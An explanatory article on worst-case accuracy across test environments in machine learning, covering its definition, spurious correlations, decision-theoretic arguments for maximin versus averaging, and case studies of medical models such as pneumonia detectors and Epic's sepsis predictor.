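# Worst-case accuracy across test environments as a measure of reliability, and its link to distributionally robust optimization

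## What is worst-case accuracy across test environments?

Worst-case accuracy is the lowest share of correct answers a machine-learning model gives on data from any one of several sources. If a program that looks for tumours on tissue slides is right 95 per cent of the time in one hospital and 70 per cent in another, its worst-case accuracy across the two hospitals is 70 per cent. The measure suits classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list. Researchers use it mostly to study how models perform on data unlike their training data.

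### The definition

A source is usually called an "environment" or "domain". In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) let environments differ in almost any aspect of how the data arose, such as the place, the year, the instrument or a deliberate intervention. Each environment has its own probability distribution over pairs of inputs and correct labels, so a disease may look different, or be more common, in one hospital than in another. The tester decides how finely to divide the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on changed data, divides tumour slides among 5 hospitals, wildlife photographs among 323 cameras and product reviews among 2,586 users.

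The theory mostly works with risk instead of accuracy. A loss function scores each prediction by how wrong it is, and the risk of a model $f$ in environment $e$, written $R^e(f)$, is its expected loss there. Give every error a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, and the risk becomes the error rate, which is one minus the accuracy. For a set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$ of tested environments, then,

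$$\text{worst-case accuracy}(f) = \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}} \text{accuracy}^e(f) = 1 - \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}} R^e(f).$$

Distributionally robust optimization is a family of training methods that try to minimize the highest risk on the right-hand side. Training normally uses a smoother loss than the 0-1 loss, so the environment with the highest loss may not be the one with the lowest accuracy.

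Worst-case accuracy depends on both the model and the set of test environments. Adding an environment can lower it but never raise it, so it is unfair to compare one model's worst-case accuracy over three hospitals with another's over thirty.

In this invented example, two models label scans at the same five hospitals. Each entry is the percentage of a hospital's scans that a model labels correctly.

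| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 68 | 90 | 68 |
| Model B | 89 | 88 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 87 | 84 |

Model A is three points ahead on the mean but sixteen points behind on the minimum. The mean counts each hospital equally, whatever its size. Pooling all the patients would give a different result. If hospital 5 had only 2 per cent of the patients and the other four shared the rest evenly, model A's pooled accuracy would be about 95 per cent, but its minimum would still be 68 per cent.

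### New environments and familiar groups

The table doesn't show whether any of the training data came from the five hospitals. This doesn't affect the calculation, but it changes what a score of 68 per cent means.

Suppose first that all five hospitals are new to the model. Out-of-distribution generalization is performance on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New United Nations documents would be an ordinary test of the program, while requests from the public, which have more colloquial phrasing and sentences of different lengths, would be an out-of-distribution test. Koh and colleagues use the term "domain generalization" when none of the test environments appear in the training data,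 as when they train a tumour detector on slides from some hospitals and test it on slides from another.

Suppose instead that the training data included patients from all five hospitals, but few from hospital 5. Koh and colleagues call this "subpopulation shift", where every test environment appears in training and only the proportions change. Here the environments are often groups, meaning subsets of one dataset that share known attributes, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The lowest accuracy across these groups is called worst-group accuracy. The proportions can be very uneven. For example, a Chinese fake-news dataset used in *Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 2,615 items on society and 236 on science.

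Real tests can mix the two cases. In one WILDS dataset, a model classifies land use from satellite images. It reached 55.3 per cent accuracy in the Americas and 32.8 per cent in Africa, which was its worst-region accuracy. Both regions were in the training data, but the test images came from later years.

Reporting practices also differ between the cases. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that most benchmarks report average accuracy over test environments and use worst-group accuracy mainly for subpopulation shift. *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning* (2025), which studies models that learn a sequence of tasks, each in a single domain, uses both worst-case and average accuracy. For each task, it takes the lowest accuracy over the domains in which the model learned other tasks, then averages these minima across tasks.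 For a domain absent from training, it defines only a mean accuracy.

When a model scores low on a group that was in the training data, the developer could have worked on the problem with the data at hand, perhaps by giving scarce examples more weight. That isn't possible for a new hospital, because the developer had no examples from it. When researchers have only a few environments, they commonly test on new ones by holding out each environment in turn and training on the rest. With five hospitals, this produces five models, so the lowest of the five scores describes the training method rather than any single model that a hospital might install.

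### Spurious correlations, cows and camels

Much of the interest in worst-case accuracy comes from models that fail because they rely on spurious correlations, which are links between an input feature and the label that hold in some environments and weaken or reverse in others. In the standard illustration, a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network gets a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then misclassifies an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

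Separate environments can reveal the shortcut. In the thought experiment, the pictures come from different countries, and 80 per cent of the cows in one environment stand on pasture, compared with 90 per cent in another. Suppose the remaining cows are on sand. A classifier that responds only to the background labels 80 per cent of the cows correctly in the first country, 90 per cent in the second, and none in a third country where every cow is on the beach. The link between a cow's shape and the word "cow" is the same in all three.

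In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs through a commercial tagging service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". Beery and colleagues did not train a classifier on camels, though later papers sometimes cite them for the whole cow-and-camel example. Their own experiment used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A neural network misclassified 19 per cent of the animals at camera locations it had trained on and 41 per cent at new ones.

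The usual way to train a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the training data and picks the model with the lowest average loss. A model can achieve a low average loss by relying on a feature that works in most of the training pictures, even if it doesn't work everywhere. For example, the model can learn to identify an animal by the background it usually appears against.

Arjovsky points out in his thesis that with unlimited pictures from even one environment, ERM would rely on a cow's shape rather than a green background, because the shape goes with the label every time and the background only nine times in ten. He attributes the problem in this example to limited data, especially when a network has more adjustable parameters than training pictures. In some harder problems, the spurious feature is the better predictor in every training environment, so more data of the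 same sort will not help.

Some researchers define a spurious correlation by causation instead of stability. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, calls a correlation spurious when two variables go together without a causal relation between them. The stability definition is more useful for worst-case accuracy, because relying on a non-causal link that held in every environment would not lower the model's accuracy in any of them. A low worst-case accuracy also doesn't prove that a model relies on a spurious feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that a model's risk can vary between environments even when the model uses only stable features. For example, accuracy may be lower at Hospital 5 because its scans are blurrier.

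Language models, like image classifiers, can pick up spurious correlations, and these do not always show up in accuracy. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could search the web or run code. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They attached an irrelevant tag, which looked like a reference to a web index, to the factual questions only. When they later put the tag on school mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40.1 per cent of them, against 0.9 per cent without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0 per cent with the tag and 84.4 per cent without. With another cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, accuracy was 81.6 per cent, against 93.4 per cent without it. The habit formed only for web search, which the model had learned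 to use well. Tags that suggested programming, attached to the mathematics problems in training, had little effect.

### Tested environments and possible ones

Model A's 68 per cent is its lowest accuracy across the five hospitals tested. A buyer would like to know the minimum over every hospital where the model might be used, but nobody can compute that from five test sets. Theorists nonetheless take the larger set as their target. Arjovsky and colleagues define out-of-distribution risk as the highest risk over all possible environments, including hypothetical ones such as an environment in which someone has switched off the Sun.

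Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, call the worst error over all possible environments the "ideal measure". They state that it cannot be obtained in real applications, but it can be on artificial datasets whose designers control every way the environments can differ. Hwang and colleagues built several such datasets to check practical measures against the ideal one.

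A model's minimum accuracy over all possible environments cannot be higher than its minimum over the tested ones, because the tested environments are some of the possible ones. Model A's accuracy at its true worst hospital is thus 68 per cent or lower. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) therefore describe the tested minimum as a biased estimate of the minimum over all environments, unless the observed environments come close to covering the full set.

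The bias can change which model looks better. Hwang and colleagues give an example with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using three environments in which ink colour agrees with the label 90, 85 and 80 per cent of the time. A model that uses only colour has a worst tested accuracy of 80 per cent, while a model that uses the shape of the digit gets 75 per cent, so the colour model looks better. If the test also includes an environment in which colour and label agree 10 per cent of the time, the colour model's worst accuracy drops to 10 per cent, while the shape model's stays at 75. How much can be learned about untested environments from a tested minimum depends on how they relate to the tested ones.

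The phrase "all possible environments" is also meaningful only if the writer specifies which changes between environments count. If these environments included a hospital where every label was the reverse of the usual one, a model that was perfect elsewhere would score zero there. Arjovsky likewise says in his thesis that the problem has no solution without assumptions about how test data relate to training data.

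Accuracy under attack is also often called "worst-case", but it is a different quantity. An attacker alters an individual input, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model answer wrongly. The attacker searches for the worst alteration to each scan separately, and a scan counts as correct only if the model still answers correctly after that alteration. Worst-case accuracy across hospitals uses unaltered scans and is the lowest accuracy on any one hospital's whole collection. Arjovsky fits attacks into the same mathematics by treating the altered data from each permitted attack as a separate environment, but that set of environments has little in common with a list of hospitals. Model B, which scores 84 per cent in its worst hospital, could still score close to zero against an attacker who could adjust individual pixels.

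## Why report the minimum instead of the average?

In the five-hospital example, a buyer must choose between model A, which has the higher mean accuracy (90 per cent to 87), and model B, which has the higher minimum (84 per cent to 68). There are two separate arguments for choosing by the minimum. The uncertainty argument is that nobody knows where the model will be used, and it may be a place like hospital 5. The coverage argument assumes that all five hospitals will use the model and that the patients of each have a claim to a tool that works. A fact that refutes one argument may not affect the other. Both also assume that the minimum provides information that simpler measurements don't, and researchers have tested this on thousands of trained models.

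### Uncertainty about the next hospital

The statistician Abraham Wald gave the uncertainty argument its classical form in 1945, in *Statistical Decision Functions Which Minimize the Maximum Risk*. A statistician must choose a procedure whose expected loss depends on some unknown fact, and has no probabilities for that fact. Wald's rule is to choose the procedure whose highest expected loss, over all the possibilities, is lowest. Here the unknown fact is which of the five hospitals the next one will resemble. A's highest error rate is 32 per cent and B's is 16, so a buyer who follows Wald chooses B. Writers who count gains instead of losses call the rule "maximin", because it maximises the minimum. In a 1950 book, Wald compared the situation to a game against nature. He thought it not unreasonable to act as if nature wants to hurt the statistician when its choice is unknown, though he did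 not believe that it does.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler offered a fuller defence in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They proposed six axioms for a person's preferences between options whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Four are routine, such as the axiom that preferences don't form cycles. The fifth, certainty independence, requires a preference between two options to stay the same when the person blends both, in the same proportion, with the same sure result.

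The sixth, uncertainty aversion, sets their theory apart. Suppose one model scores 90 per cent in city hospitals and 70 in rural ones, another does the reverse, and a buyer who doesn't know where she will work is indifferent between them. If she tosses a coin over each scan to decide which model reads it, her expected accuracy is 80 per cent in either place. Uncertainty aversion requires her to like this hedge at least as much as either model alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies all six axioms exactly when she acts as though she had a utility function $u$ and a set $C$ of probability distributions over the states, and preferred option $f$ to option $g$, or was indifferent, whenever

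$$\min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \;\geq\; \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

Expected utility is the special case in which $C$ has a single member. Larger sets can account for a pattern Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn that is half red and half black than on one with an unknown mixture, whether red or black wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits both choices.

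The theorem does not settle how large $C$ should be, and for the two models everything turns on that. Let $p$ be the share of future use that resembles hospital 5, and split the rest evenly among the other four. Across those four, A averages 95.5 per cent and B 87.75, so the expected accuracies in per cent are

$$\text{A}: \; 95.5 - 27.5p, \qquad \text{B}: \; 87.75 - 3.75p.$$

The lines cross at $p = 7.75/23.75$, or about 33 per cent. Below that share A has the higher expected accuracy, and above it B does. Using the plain mean amounts to setting the share at 20 per cent. Suppose a buyer knows only that the share lies between 5 and 25 per cent. Following Gilboa and Schmeidler, she compares the models at 25 per cent, the worst case in her range. There A is at 88.6 per cent and B at 86.8, so she still buys A. She switches to B only if she can't rule out a share above 33 per cent. The reported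 minimum corresponds to a buyer who can't rule out any share, including the case where every future patient resembles those of hospital 5.

The economist John Harsanyi, who defended expected utility, thought such caution irrational. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he described a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that she would have to fly to. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin she should turn it down, however safe flying is. Harsanyi added that someone who lived by this rule could never cross a street. He objected that maximin bases a decision entirely on one unlikely event and ignores how unlikely it is. A buyer who has good reason to think that hospitals like hospital 5 are rare would make the same mistake by relying on the minimum alone.

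Expected utility can still favour B, because utility need not be linear in accuracy. Perhaps radiologists stop trusting a tool that is right less than 80 per cent of the time, or missed tumours accumulate faster than the clinic can catch them. Suppose losing one point below 80 does as much harm as losing five points above it. A's 68 per cent at hospital 5 then counts as 20, and the break-even share falls from 33 per cent to about 11. With equal weights on the five hospitals, B now has the better average. Part of the minimum's appeal may therefore come from a dislike of very bad results, which an average can also reflect if it is taken over utility instead of accuracy. Harsanyi's objection applies to a buyer who ignores the probabilities, not to one who is cautious in this way.

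Averaging requires a probability for each hospital. If the probabilities are equal, the mean depends on how many hospitals of each kind happened to take part in the test. If three more hospitals just like hospital 5 had joined, half of the eight would be of its kind, and the means would be about 82 per cent for A and 86 for B. B would then have the higher mean instead of A, even though neither the models nor the types of hospital had changed. The minima would stay at 68 and 84, because a minimum depends only on which kinds of environment are in the test, not on how many of each there are.

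Arjovsky writes in his thesis that minimising the average risk, $\int R^e(f)\,P(e)\,de$, would make perfect sense if someone had a probability distribution $P(e)$ over the environments a model might meet. He gives two reasons for using the maximum risk instead. First, people can seldom turn what they know about future environments into a distribution. They may know that scanners differ between hospitals, for instance, but not how often each difference occurs. Second, even with a perfect $P(e)$, the integrals are often too hard to compute. The second reason matters for training over an enormous family of environments, but it has little bearing on a report about five hospitals, where the average is easy to compute. The case for reporting the minimum therefore rests on the first reason. Arjovsky himself presents the maximum as the simplest serviceable measure, and one that very hard environments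 can dominate.

Arjovsky also states when the average is the right target. If the training and test environments are independent draws from one large population of environments, and the developer knows nothing else about that population, then ordinary ERM training is essentially the best way to get a low average risk in new environments. He finds these conditions too strong for most problems he cares about, because test environments often come from a different population than the training ones. He also finds them too weak, because developers usually know something about how environments differ.

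A supplier who tests a model in a random sample of a country's hospitals, then sells it to others picked the same way, can defend the mean accuracy as an estimate of what the typical customer will get. That defence fails if the supplier tested wherever a hospital agreed to share its scans, because those hospitals may be larger, richer or better equipped than the rest. The minimum across them doesn't estimate anything in particular either, but it does show how badly the model did in at least one real hospital.

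### Coverage of every hospital

The uncertainty about $p$ disappears if a national health service installs a single model in all five hospitals and knows that hospital 5 has 2 per cent of the patients. The uncertainty argument then gives no reason to prefer B, but the patients at hospital 5 will still get a tool that is wrong on almost a third of their scans.

A pooled average can hide this kind of failure. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes how models rely on spurious correlations, including rules of thumb in clinical data, so that average accuracy may be high while accuracy in some subgroups is unacceptably low. The misleading feature can be race or gender, in which case the errors fall systematically on minority groups. Hospital 5 has only 2 per cent of the patients, so if A's accuracy there fell from 68 per cent to zero, A's pooled score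 would drop by only about 1.4 points.

The philosophical model for the coverage argument is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would accept social and economic inequalities only where these bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, which he called the difference principle. By analogy, the health service would judge a model by the hospital it serves worst. Rawls derived his principle from a choice under uncertainty, which is why Harsanyi could attack it with the story of the flight, but the duty it expresses still holds once people know their place in society.

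Rawls thought maximin suited cases in which the chooser has little basis for probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with intolerable outcomes. He did not recommend it as a general rule for uncertain choices. The second condition is hard to meet here. Out of 10,000 scans at the five hospitals, 200 come from hospital 5. Switching from A to B prevents 32 errors among those 200 but causes about 760 more among the other 9,800, and few people would consider that increase minor. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) adds that the criterion is not meant for small-scale situations, and one of its examples is how a doctor should treat patients. A buyer of a diagnostic program who appeals to Rawls is therefore using his idea in a way he seems not to have intended.

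Harsanyi gives a medical example in which two people have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. On Harsanyi's reading, the difference principle gives the drug to the second patient because he is worse off, even though the first would gain far more from it. The hospital example has the same structure whenever helping the worst-served group greatly harms the others. In addition, the group with the lowest accuracy need not be the worst off in any other way. Hospital 5, for example, might be a wealthy clinic with an unusual scanner.

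In machine learning, the coverage argument is usually called minimax fairness. Natalia Martinez, Martin Bertran and Guillermo Sapiro, in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020), and Emily Diana and colleagues, in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2021), judge a model by its highest error on any group. Many earlier definitions of fairness required equal error rates across groups, which a developer can achieve by making the model worse where it does well. For example, a model that scored 68 per cent at all five hospitals would meet that requirement but would be no better than model A at any of them. Its minimum would be the same as A's and lower than B's.

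The claim that every hospital should get an *adequate* tool is weaker than either Rawls's principle or minimax fairness, and it may be the most persuasive version of the argument. If experts set the standard at 80 per cent, a model meets it everywhere exactly when its minimum is at least 80, so B passes and A fails. An inspector needs the minimum to check this, because no average, however weighted, shows whether a model meets the standard at every hospital. On this view, though, raising the minimum from 84 to 90 is worth no more than the same gain at any other hospital, so the standard supports reporting the minimum but not always choosing the model with the highest one. The standard also allows a health service that knows which hospital each scan comes from to use A in four hospitals and B in the fifth, an option the table doesn't show.

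### Can accuracy on familiar data stand in for the minimum?

Labelled data from many hospitals are expensive to collect. Testers wouldn't need them if a model's accuracy on new samples from its training sources already determined its accuracy at the hospital where it does worst. Researchers call accuracy on those new samples in-distribution accuracy, and contrast it with out-of-distribution accuracy, which is measured on data that differ from the training sources.

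In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to the large neural networks of the time. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, tested each model on both, and plotted its accuracy on one against its accuracy on the other, using a probit scale, which stretches the axis near 0 and 100 per cent. On many pairs, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a later reconstruction of it, the line accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.995$). Using more training data or a different network moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

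One of their tests measures the minimum directly, using the satellite images in WILDS, with training pictures from 2002 to 2013 and test pictures from 2016 to 2018. Miller and colleagues scored each model by its average accuracy and by its accuracy in the worst of five world regions, leaving out models below 10 per cent. In-distribution accuracy predicted both, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. A pair like A and B, in which the model with the higher mean has a much lower minimum, would be rare among these models. Someone who picked the model with the best in-distribution accuracy could expect close to the best worst-region accuracy too.

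This result has two limitations. First, the worst region was generally Africa, so the minimum over five regions was in practice the score on one fixed set of African images. It would be a harder test if the worst environment varied from model to model. Second, even if the line ranks models correctly, their worst-region accuracy can differ from their in-distribution accuracy. The land-use model that the WILDS team tested did far worse in Africa than in the Americas, and nobody could have predicted the size of that gap from in-distribution accuracy without first fitting the line, which requires labelled African images.

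Miller and colleagues proposed a simple theory of why such lines appear. There are two equally common labels, $+1$ and $-1$. The inputs for each label form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with its centre at $\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other, and a spread of $\sigma$. In the new environment the centre moves to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the probit transform. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of $\Delta$, the two accuracies satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

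$$\left| \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) \right| \leq \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, which leaves a straight line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, values from a simulation, a model with 80 per cent accuracy in the old environment gets about 72 per cent in the new one, and a model with 95 per cent gets about 88, so the scores fall but their order stays the same.

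The argument depends on the shift being unrelated to the model. Miller and colleagues point out that if an adversary who knows the models picks $\Delta$, the relation can stop being linear. Taking the minimum is a mild version of the adversary's choice, because the tester selects the environment after seeing how the model did. The more varied the environments, the more that selection can disrupt the linear relation.

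Their clearest exception to the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data was the WILDS tumour slides, where they trained models on slides from three hospitals and tested them on slides from a fourth. Models that scored 95 per cent on new slides from the first three hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the fourth. The spread remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. Pre-training on a large photograph collection did not strengthen the correlation, though heavily altering the training images narrowed the range. A buyer who compared these models only on familiar slides could not tell which ones would work at the new hospital.

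A larger study found that neither pattern is typical. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues took nine kinds of network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained them further on new tasks. The study covered over 31,000 networks and 172 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets. Some pairs showed the rising line. On others, networks with nearly identical in-distribution scores had widely different out-of-distribution scores, as on the tumour slides. On a few, every network failed in the new environment, and elsewhere the points showed no clear pattern. The researchers never saw a downward trend, in which networks with higher in-distribution scores did systematically worse out of distribution.

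Wenzel and colleagues conclude that when a developer has only one dataset, in-distribution accuracy is still the best single predictor of accuracy on a new one. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images and accuracy under adversarial attack were worse predictors, and they added little once in-distribution accuracy was taken into account. Accuracy on other out-of-distribution datasets was a better predictor than in-distribution accuracy. The researchers averaged those other scores, so their finding supports testing on several datasets but doesn't favour the minimum over the mean. The best architecture had an average error of 10 per cent in distribution and 36 per cent out of distribution.

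Several algorithms try to estimate a model's accuracy in a new environment from unlabelled data, for example by checking how confident the model is or how often two models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, reports that they fail on datasets whose groups carry a strong spurious correlation. When the researchers split a set of pictures by the type of object shown, which creates groups without such a correlation, the predicted and true rankings of models agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. People most often report worst-group accuracy for datasets with strong spurious correlations, so testers need labels for them.

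### Failures inside a single environment

The steady upward trends led some researchers to think that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. If they were common, a model that exploited them would gain accuracy in-distribution but lose it out-of-distribution, and the line would slope down. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant "nuisance" features, are enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated. They also proved a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of a linear classifier under these conditions.

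In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took benchmarks on which out-of-distribution accuracy had risen with in-distribution accuracy and looked for subsets on which it fell. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which test images each model classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of a given size on which the two accuracies had the lowest possible correlation. To guard against chance results, they measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

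The most striking result is for chest X-rays, where the models learned from four collections and were tested on a fifth, MIMIC, with 71,433 images. The correlation was 0.86 over all of MIMIC but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 images, 77 per cent of the total. On wildlife photographs from a new camera location, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on about 1,000 images, 16 per cent of the set. The effect was much smaller on PACS, a collection of drawings and photographs, where the largest clearly negative subset had 250 images, or 6 per cent.

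A trend can run one way on three quarters of the images and the other way on the full set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model scores 80 per cent in distribution and a second scores 90. On 770 of 1,000 new images, the first model scores 76 per cent and the second 74. On the remaining 230, the first scores 50 per cent and the second 80. Overall, the first model scores about 70 per cent and the second about 75, because the second model's 30-point lead on the smaller group outweighs its 2-point deficit on the larger one.

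Searching tens of thousands of images for a subset with a negative correlation might turn one up by luck. Salaudeen and colleagues answer part of this worry well. For chest X-rays, the correlation stayed negative when the models used in the search and those used in the final check came from different architecture families, though its strength changed. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the method was not merely collecting hard or mislabelled images. But the final check used new models on the same images, so it did not test whether patients of the same description at another hospital would show the same reversal. The subsets are also hard to describe. The X-ray subset had somewhat more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung, 68 per cent against 61 overall, and automatic captions for the other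 datasets gave inconsistent results.

Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of aggregation, and in the conference version that it "can be" one. Models trained on paired images and text, with no further training on these datasets, showed positive correlations even on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of robustness, since the test images may have been in the models' training data, or both sets may be equally unlike that data.

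These findings weaken the case that a rising line means models have no harmful shortcuts. They are compatible with the work of Wenzel and colleagues, who studied whole datasets and cautioned against drawing broad conclusions from test sets built to be adversarial. The findings also show a limitation of reporting the minimum, because each environment's score is still an average. If MIMIC had the lowest accuracy of several hospital collections, its overall accuracy would be the reported minimum. A developer could raise that minimum by switching to models with better in-distribution accuracy, even though accuracy would tend to fall on 55,000 of MIMIC's 71,433 images.

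## Which high-stakes settings motivate it, and what do tests in them report?

The five hospitals in the running example are invented, but medical researchers have measured similar gaps between real ones. Other researchers have looked for such gaps in satellite mapping, driving, online moderation and software agents. Many of these tests report a range across sites, the score at one new site or a measure other than accuracy, so readers have to work out the worst-case accuracy themselves.

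### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of providers in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both, and tested each version in all three hospital systems on patients not in its training data.

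Accuracy would have been a poor measure here. Only about 1 per cent of the NIH and Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so a model that never reported the disease would be right about 99 per cent of the time. Zech and colleagues relied mainly on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

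| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.695 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.717 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.733 |

On a pooled test set of new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, the model trained on both had an AUC of 0.931, well above its score in either system alone. Pooled AUC can exceed the AUC at each hospital because it also compares patients from different hospitals, whereas pooled accuracy always lies between the lowest and highest accuracy of the parts. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2 per cent of NIH's, so about 92 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, while about 80 per cent of those without it came from NIH. Given a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, a program that ignored the lungs and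 gave every Mount Sinai patient the higher score would rank the pair correctly about 73 per cent of the time and tie on another 25 per cent. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tested such a rule.

A network trained to name the hospital system instead of the disease was right on more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, so the images contained the information needed for this shortcut. The researchers then built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, that differed only in how common pneumonia was in each half. When the rate was 5 per cent in both systems, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common in one system as in the other, the model's score on pooled patients from the two systems rose, but its score in Indiana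 did not. This is good evidence that the model used the difference in rates, although Zech and colleagues could not determine what else about the hospitals might have affected it.

When each hospital system is scored separately, the jointly trained model did best at the new hospital in Indiana and worst at NIH, which had supplied training data. The headline comparison makes Indiana look like the weak point because it sets 0.815 there against 0.931 on pooled data from the training hospitals. The Indiana score is uncertain, with only 39 cases of pneumonia and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. Even so, a doctor at NIH would have learned more from the lowest single-system score than from either headline number.

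### Sepsis alerts in four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can treat more successfully if they recognise it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and others tested the model independently on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. Its AUC was 0.63, and it missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all stays. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites the model as the standard example of medical AI that passed its developer's checks but failed in use.

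In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each customer can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the systems, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

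| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients without sepsis correctly left alone (%) | 83 | 88 | 94 | 96 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis (%) | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Median warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions (%) | 4.1 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The first version, which ran silently alongside the second, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same four systems. The update raised the lowest AUC to 0.82, a much larger gain than in the highest. Wong and colleagues report the full range and advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

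Which system is worst depends on the measure. Michigan has the lowest AUC and the lowest share of correct alerts, but Emory's doctors get the shortest warning. Oregon has the second-lowest AUC and the highest share of correct alerts, partly because sepsis is more common there.

A buyer who chose by worst-case accuracy across the four hospital systems would pick a program that never raised an alert over the sepsis model. Calculated from the rates in the table, the model's accuracy is about 82 per cent in Michigan, 86 in Oregon, 93 at Emory and 95 at MetroHealth. The program that never raised an alert would be more accurate in all four, with a low of about 94 per cent in Oregon. Accuracy is an unsuitable measure within each hospital, and taking the minimum across hospitals can't fix this. One remedy is to treat patients with and without sepsis as separate groups, since a program that never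 raised an alert would have zero accuracy on patients with sepsis.

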